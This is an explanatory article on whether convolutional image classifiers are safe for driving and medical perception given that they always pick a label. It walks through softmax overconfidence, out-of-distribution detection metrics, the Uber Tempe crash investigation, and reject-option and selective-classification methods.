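# Should convolutional networks be trusted in safety-critical perception when they cannot reliably refuse unfamiliar inputs?

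## How a convolutional network classifies, and what it does with an unfamiliar input

A convolutional neural network is a computer program most commonly used to assign each image a label from a fixed list. Its developers don't write rules for recognising a stop sign or a tumour, but train it on images that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. In some applications, a wrong label can injure someone. Carmakers use these networks to find pedestrians and read road signs, hospitals use them to flag disease on scans, and aviation engineers are developing them to locate runways and other aircraft.

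A classifier's labels come from its training set, and a camera on a road will sooner or later record something that fits none of them. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs, those unlike the training data, out-of-distribution (OOD). Inputs from the same source and conditions as the training data are in-distribution (ID). An ordinary classifier assigns one of its labels to every input, whether ID or OOD.

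People who work on safety disagree about what follows from this. Some think a classifier with this property should not be used where lives depend on it. Others would still use it, but would let it decline to answer when its confidence is low, let it mark objects as unknown, pass difficult images to a person, or design the surrounding system so that a wrong label does little harm.

### From pixels to features

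A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have three rows and three columns, with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row. Over a uniform patch of sky, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch with a dark left column (value 0) and a bright right column (value 10), the sum is 30. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, has large values at vertical edges where the image goes from dark on the left to light on the right. A layer contains many filters, each with its own feature map, and training sets the filters' weights.

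The filter uses the same nine weights across the whole image, so an edge produces the same value on the left as on the right. Sharing weights also means the layer needs fewer of them. In the older fully connected layer, every unit receives every value from the layer before, which requires many more weights. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) says convolution was introduced because networks with that many weights are hard to train and easily fit the training images too closely to work on new ones.

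Most networks then set negative values to zero and shrink the maps by pooling, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The next layer applies its filters to these maps instead of to the pixels, so its features are combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers can detect larger patterns, such as an eight-sided outline. The network then flattens its last maps into a single list. An example network in *Deep Learning, Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook on signal and image processing, has 16 final maps of 14 by 14 values, which make a list of 3,136 numbers.

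### Logits, softmax and a mattress

The last layer computes one score per label, the logit. In the notation of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the logit of label k is ℓₖ = wₖ · z, where z is the list of features and wₖ is a list of weights for that label. A feature common in training images of stop signs will tend to have a positive weight for "stop", so the logit works as a tally of evidence. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

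pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to one.

Suppose a network with three labels (stop, yield and speed limit) receives an image of a mattress on the road. The mattress has straight edges, corners and a pale border around a red cover, and these features raise the logit for "stop". If the logits are 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5, their exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1.6, which total about 407.8. Dividing each by the total gives 98.9% stop, 0.7% yield and 0.4% speed limit. These logits are invented, but every softmax classifier performs this calculation.

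The network has no output that means "none of these". Its three probabilities sum to one whatever the picture contains, so the largest, called the softmax confidence, cannot fall below one third. Even at one third, a program that takes the top label still returns a road sign. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes a network in this position as "forced to choose a class label".

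Softmax also discards information that might have helped. Subtracting 5 from each logit in the example gives 1.0, −4.0 and −4.5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. A mattress may produce far less evidence for "stop" than a real stop sign does, and the confidence will not reflect the difference. *Playing it safe with machine learning*, an explainer from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown an elephant. The picture contains fewer matching patterns overall, but the two probabilities still add up to 100%.

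So 98.9% is at best the chance of "stop" given that one of the three labels is right, not the chance that the object on the road is a stop sign. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this condition the closed set assumption. A model trained on cats and dogs, for example, implicitly assumes that no other classes exist.

Some unfamiliar inputs score lower than the mattress. Dietterich shows a map of the features inside a network trained on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Many images from the other four classes lie towards the middle of the map, but others overlap with the known classes. Inputs less like the training data don't necessarily get lower confidence either. For a common family of networks, there is a proof that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training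 data in almost any direction.

Networks that don't use convolution can have the same problem. Many current perception systems use transformers, which relate each patch of an image to the other patches instead of sliding filters over it. A transformer that ends in a softmax over stop, yield and speed limit would also have to give the mattress one of those three labels. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists both convolutional networks and vision transformers as the usual foundations of camera-based 3D perception. Convolution remains in use where computing hardware is limited. *Fast-BEV++* (2025), which describes a driving system meant to run on a vehicle's own computer, reports the system's speeds with a convolutional network, ResNet-50.

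The forced choice comes from the closed list of labels. Vision-language models, which match images against written descriptions, also choose from a finite list when they run, even though a user can write any descriptions. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that such models frequently misclassify objects missing from the list, and that adding ever more classes made performance worse on both known and unknown objects. Some networks replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each label, which allows all the scores to be low at once, but training only on road signs does not ensure that they will be low for a mattress.

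### Ambiguous, changed and novel inputs

A faded sign half hidden by a branch is a different problem. If the visible part could belong to a stop sign or a yield sign, the logits might be 3.0, 2.9 and −1.0, and the probabilities 52%, 47% and 1%. Softmax works well here because the low confidence correctly reflects the ambiguity. A similar medical case is a brain scan on the border between normal ageing and early Alzheimer's disease, on which two specialists might disagree.

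*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes the two problems as grounds for "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection". More pictures of half-hidden signs will not reveal what is behind this branch, but labelled pictures of mattresses would help the network recognise mattresses. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty data uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce, and the second model uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Softmax confidence measures how far one label leads the others, and it tracks data uncertainty much better than model uncertainty.

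An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. The object may belong to a novel class, for which the network has no label (semantic shift), or a known kind of object may appear under changed conditions, such as new weather, light or sensor quality (covariate shift). On the road, the mattress is a novel class for the sign classifier, while a stop sign at night is a changed condition for a network trained on daytime images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for medical imaging, includes both kinds of input for a network that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on one type of MRI scan. Scans of the same type from a scanner model withheld from training were the changed conditions, and scans showing stroke damage were the novel class.

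The two kinds of shift call for different responses. An ideal network would still label a stop sign in fog correctly, but none of its labels fits the mattress. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that most researchers therefore want networks to cope with changed conditions and to detect novel classes. They make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the network to reject anything that departs from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues favor this approach in medicine because privacy rules often keep training sets too small for a network to cope well with a new scanner, so detecting the change may be more useful. Both kinds of shift can also occur together, as with a mattress at night.

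Neither kind is the same as leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds or patients for which a system's makers specify that it works. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may still fail to learn the European sign because it appears in only a few training images. A car can therefore encounter unfamiliar inputs even on its approved roads.

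Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs as near or far OOD, according to how closely they resemble the known classes. For the three-label network, a no-entry sign is near OOD because it shares its colours, mounting and setting with the training signs, while the mattress is far OOD. In the brain-scan tests, stroke damage is near OOD and an MRI scan of the heart is far OOD. Classifiers usually have more trouble telling near OOD inputs from familiar ones.

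Papers draw the line between near and far OOD differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) counts a change of imaging technique as far, but *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) classes CT scans as near OOD for a network trained on chest X-rays, and Gutbrod and colleagues also class them as near for their MRI network. A "far OOD" result in one paper can therefore be about the kind of image that another paper calls near.

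Dietterich thinks far examples get too much attention, because a network trained to read handwritten digits on envelopes is unlikely to receive a picture of a shirt. His own project sorted freshwater insects into 54 classes in a country that has about 1,200 species of them, so most of the problem inputs were close relatives of the known classes, along with stones and leaves. His argument applies less well to roads, where far examples do occur, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van.

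### Where the classifier sits in a vehicle

Hodge and colleagues describe autonomous systems as a sequence of four stages: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a self-driving car, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software identifies objects and surfaces in the recordings, planning software predicts what will happen next and chooses a course, and controllers carry it out. The planning software uses the perception software's output as fact, including any errors. If the perception software classifies the mattress as a stop sign, the car may brake for a junction that does not exist.

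Perception software also has to find objects before it can name them. The two common methods, object detection and segmentation, both involve classification. An object detector draws boxes on the image and computes label scores for each box. It typically produces about a thousand candidates, discards those whose scores fall below a threshold and merges duplicates. Segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or car.

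Many detectors include a background class, which covers scenery, surfaces and objects outside the classes they are meant to find. This class resembles a "none of these" option, but it does not solve the problem, because the system ignores whatever it classifies as background. Training images often contain unlabelled objects, and *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that the detector explicitly learns these as background. It can then classify a mattress as background too. A segmentation network may label the mattress's pixels as road, which a planner would treat as a surface to drive on.

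The background class does not reliably prevent the opposite error either. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors trained to reject everything except their target classes still labelled unknown objects as known ones, often with very high confidence. Which error occurs depends partly on how closely the object resembles the known classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors were more likely to give a known label to objects close to the known classes and mostly overlooked very different ones. This pattern held on average across convolutional detectors and a transformer.

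### Refusals, and how to score them

Three of the proposed remedies change what happens after the softmax. With abstention, the system returns no label when some measure of confidence is too low, and its coverage is the share of inputs it labels. Human deferral passes the input to a person to decide. Open-set recognition requires the classifier itself to label known classes correctly and mark objects of novel classes as unknown.

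All three need a way to tell which inputs to hold back. Softmax confidence is the obvious candidate, but a 95% threshold would hold back the half-hidden sign (52%) and accept the mattress (98.9%). Many researchers therefore look for a better OOD score, a number the system computes for each input and compares with a threshold. Below, a higher score means a stranger input.

The usual summary of such a score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose four familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.15, 0.7 and 0.9. The unfamiliar image scores higher in nine of the twelve possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

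AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. If the detector accepts three of ten unfamiliar images at that threshold, FPR@95 is 30%.

AUROC and FPR@95 can disagree badly. Suppose that eighteen of twenty familiar images score 0.1, the other two score 0.7 and 0.8, and ten unfamiliar images all score 0.5. An unfamiliar image outscores a familiar one in 90% of pairs, so the AUROC is a respectable 0.90. But a threshold that accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images must lie above 0.7, so it also accepts all ten unfamiliar images, and FPR@95 is 100%.

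Even when a detector has a good FPR@95, the threshold rejects one familiar input in twenty. A system that classifies ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Some authors reverse the measure. Dietterich sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then counts the resulting false alarms, and considers this the figure most relevant to safety. The two measures have similar enough names that a reader has to check which rate the author held at 95%.

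For object detectors, AUROC and FPR@95 also leave out objects the detector misses entirely, a problem Montoya and colleagues set out to correct. The detector computes an OOD score only for the boxes it draws. If it treats a mattress as background, the mattress gets no box and no score, so the miss affects neither measure.

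## The case against trust: a classifier that must always answer is unsafe

The main objection to using these classifiers where a wrong label can injure someone does not depend on their being inaccurate. A network could label every image in its test set correctly, and the objection would still apply. It has five premises:

1. A system working in the open world will meet things that its training set does not contain.
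2. The classifier gives those things one of its known labels.
3. Its confidence does not warn that the label is wrong.
4. The software that steers and brakes acts on the label.
5. Tests on familiar data contain no such inputs, so they cannot show how often this happens.

If all five claims hold, the system will sometimes hurt people in ways that its test results gave no reason to expect. Few people dispute that the world contains surprises, but the claims about confidence, control and testing need qualifying.

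### Surprises on approved roads

Mary Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, uses the example of a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco intersection. In a podcast interview with Ian Krietzberg, she said she was certain that no self-driving car had him in its training set. Developers could add jugglers, but they would need pictures in many poses, outfits and lighting conditions, and she is sure that every training set is incomplete in some way. Dietterich likewise says in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that machine learning systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty". He wants developers to build an outer loop around the network that detects novelties, collects data on them, and then retrains and rechecks the system.

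Construction also changes familiar roads. By mid-November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that repeated incidents in construction zones had prompted California's regulators to intervene. These incidents are only indirect evidence about classifiers, because a car can recognise every cone and still choose a bad path between them. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) counts mishandling new construction zones as a reasoning failure.

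A plain classifier will label the juggler anyway because of how softmax is calculated. But a complete perception system may have an extra category for unknown objects, and the car in the best-known fatal crash of this kind had one.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common kind of network eventually becomes more confident as its inputs become stranger. The theorem covers networks built from convolutional and fully connected layers, the usual kinds of pooling, and ReLU (rectified linear unit), a step that sets negative values to zero.

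The proof starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise affine. For any one image, each ReLU is either on, passing its value through, or off, giving zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network does nothing except multiply by fixed weights and add constants. Each logit is then an affine function of the pixels:

ℓₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Here vₖ holds one weight per pixel value and aₖ is a constant. Max pooling fits the same formula because, while the same position in each block holds the largest value, pooling only copies that value. If a change to the image switches a unit on or off, the weights and constants change. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own affine formula.

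If we multiply every pixel of an image x by a number α and let α grow, the input αx moves in a straight line away from the all-black image. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit for label k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. Write sₖ for vₖ · x, the rate at which the logit changes as α grows, and let m be the label with the highest rate. The softmax confidence in m is

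pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − sₘ) + aⱼ − aₘ))

where the sum runs over the other labels. Every sⱼ − sₘ is negative, so a large enough α makes each exponential as small as one likes, and pₘ approaches 1. The argument fails only if two labels tie for the highest rate. Hein and colleagues assume that no two labels have identical weights within a region, which they consider a very mild condition. Ties then occur only for a negligible set of directions, and this is why the result holds for "almost" every input.

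Suppose that in the last region the road-sign network has logits of 0.6α − 1 for "stop", 0.5α for "yield" and 0.1α for "speed limit". At α = 10, "stop" and "yield" both have a logit of 5 and a probability just under 50%. At α = 100, the logits are 59, 50 and 10, and the network is 99.99% confident in "stop". The picture has become no more like a stop sign, but the "stop" logit grows slightly faster than the "yield" logit, and the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between the logits.

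Neither a confidence threshold nor temperature scaling can catch these inputs. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant, which slows their growth but does not stop it. Hein and colleagues also prove that some classifiers avoid this problem. In radial basis function networks, an older design, the logits approach zero as an input moves away from the training examples, so the probabilities even out. With three labels, each would approach one third.

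### What happens with real images

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. A photograph of a mattress has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a stop sign. It is unfamiliar because of what it shows, and the theorem doesn't establish how confident the network will be about it.

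Networks can still be overconfident when pixel values are kept within the permitted range. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled each one up until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident in some label. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range. On all four datasets they tried, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. These images are valid inputs, but odd ones. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about seven in eight values to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with darker specks.

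With ordinary pictures the results were more mixed:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.2% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs of other objects | 76.4% | 71.5% |

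The digit network's confidence was excellent for detecting photographs as unfamiliar but poor for detecting letters. The CIFAR-10 network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on its own test images, where its confidence averaged 94.9%, but the two ranges overlapped so much that FPR@95 was above 70% in both tests. Confidence therefore sometimes helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but a designer can't count on it, and the case against trust requires no stronger claim.

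Training can also reduce a network's confidence on some unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut FPR@95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images, the rate barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. Even the retrained networks reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was scaled far enough.

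These experiments used small images and 2018 networks, and softmax confidence is only one possible OOD score. But USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025), an account of a university workshop on self-driving trucks and other autonomous systems, still names overconfidence as AI's big problem in safety-critical uses.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself with software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the most detailed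 public account of how changes in a classifier's label can contribute to a death.

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", for unknown objects. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
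|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
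| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict where things would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed, so it lost the woman's previous movements each time it relabelled her. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated such an object as static and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The woman was walking across the road, but until 1.2 seconds before impact the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or move parallel to the car.

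By then the car could not stop in time within Uber's braking limits. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the human operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead.

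The operator's job was to watch the road and intervene in emergencies like this one. According to records from the content providers, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. Some months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

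The crash supports the premise that control software acts on labels. A wrong label leads to a wrong action, and in this case a change of label also erased the position data that would have shown the woman crossing. If the software had kept those data, it could probably have coped with a wrong label. When it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had roughly 48 metres in which to stop. From 44.6 mph, it needed about 42 metres within its own braking limits.

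In a later crash, a wrong assumption overrode a correct measurement. In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that Cruise attributed the crash to a model that estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus. The model rejected lidar data that had located the bus correctly.

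A wrong label is dangerous when the correct label would require a different action. Mistaking a tiger in the road for a cow matters less, because a car should stop for either.

The Tempe crash fits the rest of the argument less well, because Uber's software could label an object "other" instead of choosing a known class. It did so several times without becoming more cautious. An "unknown" output protects people only if the planning software responds to it, for example by slowing down or keeping clear. The switching between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second could also have served as a warning that the system could not identify the object, but Uber had not designed the planner to use it that way.

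The crash is also not a clean example of a convolutional network failing on an unfamiliar photograph. The NTSB attributes every label in its timeline to radar or lidar, not to the cameras. And the woman with the bicycle was a familiar kind of road user doing something the designers had not accounted for.

That omission also complicates the premise about testing, because jaywalkers were not rare. Uber trained its operators to look out for them, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely in autonomous mode. The software still made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which can be too few trips to reveal a truly rare event: something that happens on one trip in 100,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 50,000. But the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risks of its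 system's limitations, which is a different failing from having no way to discover them.

The premise holds for tests on held-out images from the same source as the training data, which will not show what a network does with an unfamiliar object such as a mattress. Developers can also test with deliberately unfamiliar images and on real roads, but showing that a system meets a safety target takes far more than good accuracy.

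After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Volvo separately simulated the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system had disabled in autonomous mode. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and in it the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. None of these measures involved a better way of refusing to label an object.

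### Perception without top-down reasoning

The software in Tempe had trouble classifying the woman, but it failed more seriously at working out what she was doing. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) makes failures of this second kind central to her case against current machine learning.

Cummings borrows a distinction from cognitive science between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, and top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps using experience and expectation. A driver on a snowy road sees fragments of a lane marking and infers where the rest of it runs. In her view, machine learning does only the bottom-up half. A network learns that certain mathematical relationships between pixels go with a label, and when snow or a branch disturbs those relationships, it has nothing else to use. She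 calls this brittleness, the inability to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping within clear lane lines takes skill, and stopping at a visible stop sign means applying a rule. Recognising a stop sign half covered by leaves takes knowledge, and dealing with contradictory signs takes expertise. Drivers need more top-down reasoning as uncertainty grows, so Cummings expects automated systems to do well on sunny, well-marked roads and to fail as conditions become less like these. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it. Cummings dismisses this as "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because each new sensor or condition creates another gap to fill.

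Her criticism covers much more than a classifier's inability to refuse, and adding an "unknown" label would address very little of it. One of her examples is a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a lorry. The lorry's driver reversed slowly to gain room, expecting the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not drive in reverse, and the two collided. A perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would not have helped, because a lorry is a familiar object. She also criticises companies that treat an impressive demonstration as proof that a product is ready, and calls for regulators and companies to agree on certification tests.

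Cummings's claim that machine learning "fundamentally" lacks top-down reasoning was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* agrees with her that reasoning is becoming the main obstacle, but presents large language models, including those that also process images, as a promising way to supply it. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) adds a separate layer of commonsense reasoning to a deep-learning perception system and tests it in a driving simulator. If either approach works on real roads, her criticism will still apply to the convolutional classifier, but no longer to the whole vehicle.

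In her conference slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings rules out generative AI in safety-critical systems. In a Physics Today *Q&A* in September 2026, she pointed out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and argued that people in medicine, transport and defence underestimate how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. Her objection is about reliability, and it could apply even to a system that reasons well most of the time.

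In *IEEE Spectrum*, Cummings called it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI, or even a pause. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she again lists poor handling of uncertainty among the faults of self-driving cars, and again recommends strict testing and governance over outright bans. She told Krietzberg that she asks only for cars slightly better than the average human driver, and that she would welcome Waymo's cars on slow urban routes, such as from an airport to a city centre. Rotating lights confuse computer vision in ways that researchers don't know how to fix, so she proposes a simple remedy, which is for a car that recognises a fire engine nearby to pull over until the engine has gone.

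The survey describes the bottleneck as moving away from perception, but Cummings told Krietzberg that most of the problems she finds in crash data are still in perception. In her latest experiment, her team drove several recent car models towards an inflatable pedestrian dummy at 40 mph, repeating the test a couple of hundred times, and found that one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect it. A dummy is not quite a person, but pedestrians are among the first things any such system learns to recognise. Better handling of unfamiliar inputs would not by itself fix a failure to detect something so familiar.

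## The case for abstention: let the network decline when its confidence is low

A designer can have the system abstain when the softmax confidence is low, without changing the network. People who argue against trusting the network assume instead that the classifier answers every time.

Supporters of abstention argue that the rest of a system can usually cope better with a missing label than with a wrong one. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can check its GPS data or alert the driver when it is unsure about a road sign. If it had misread the sign, it would have no reason to do either. The researchers would rather turn most of a classifier's errors into refusals than keep pursuing perfect accuracy.

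Abstention also lets a developer choose a maximum error rate and prove that the system's answers will almost certainly stay within it, provided the images it receives in use come from the same source as its test images.

### Chow's rule

The theory goes back to the character-reading machines of the 1950s. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for trading errors against rejections. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and declining to answer costs c. If the top label has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Declining is cheaper when

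1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c

Setting c = 0.1 makes one error as bad as ten refusals, so the system should decline whenever the top probability is below 90%. The network assigns "stop" a probability of 52% for the half-hidden sign, which gives answering an expected loss of 0.48. The system declines because the loss from declining is 0.1. It would answer if the top probability were 95%, since the expected loss from answering would then be 0.05.

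The rule can work well over many images. Suppose that of 100 signs, 80 have a top probability of 99%, 15 have 80% and 5 have 52%. A network that answers every time will make about 0.8 + 3 + 2.4 = 6.2 errors. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, it declines the last 20 signs for a penalty of 2 and makes about 0.8 errors on the rest, for a total of 2.8. Its error rate on the signs it answers is 1%.

Some errors in driving or medicine are worse than others, and the rule extends to cover this. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version: the system finds the label with the lowest expected loss and declines if even that loss exceeds c, the loss assigned to declining. Suppose that missing a stop sign has a loss of 10 and any other error has a loss of 1. The system gives a sign a 95% probability of being "yield", 4% "stop" and 1% "speed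 limit". Answering "yield" has an expected loss of 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.41, and the other labels have higher ones. With c = 0.1, the system should decline, although a single threshold on softmax confidence would have accepted "yield" at 95%.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a network only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can be stricter for classes where the network tends to be overconfident.

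### Choosing an error rate

It can also be hard to choose a value for c. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the costs of disengaging an autopilot. They prefer to set a tolerable error rate and answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it. They therefore weigh coverage against selective risk, the error rate on the answered inputs. In the example of 100 signs, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 1%.

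Franc and colleagues proved that a designer ends up with the same kind of strategy whether they fix the penalty for refusing, the selective risk or the coverage. The system should answer when the expected error is below some threshold and decline when it is above it. It doesn't need exact probabilities for this, as long as its confidence ranks inputs correctly from safest to riskiest.

A target for selective risk, however, limits only the average error rate, so the system can answer some inputs whose individual risk is much higher. If the target for the 100 signs were 4%, the system could answer the 80 easy ones and also the 15 with a top probability of 80%, because 3.8 expected errors in 95 answers is exactly 4%. Each of those 15 answers would have a one-in-five chance of being wrong. To make every answer reliable, the threshold has to be set on individual risk, as in Chow's rule.

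Geifman and El-Yaniv's method finds the threshold for an already trained network. It requires labelled images that the network has not seen in training, and works as follows:

1. Sort the images by softmax confidence.
2. Try a threshold, and count the errors among the images above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from that count.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more images. If not, raise it.
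5. Repeat, halving the range of candidates each time.

The upper bound allows for luck. If the network made k errors on m accepted images, the bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. With δ = 0.001, a true error rate above b would produce a result this good less than once in a thousand times. For example, if the network made no errors on 1,000 accepted images, the equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, and b is about 0.69%. The search tests several thresholds, about 13 for 5,000 images, so the method divides δ among them to keep the overall chance of a false guarantee below one in a thousand.

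Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on three standard collections of photographs, with δ = 0.001:

| Images and network | Target error | Error on answered test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), VGG-16 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
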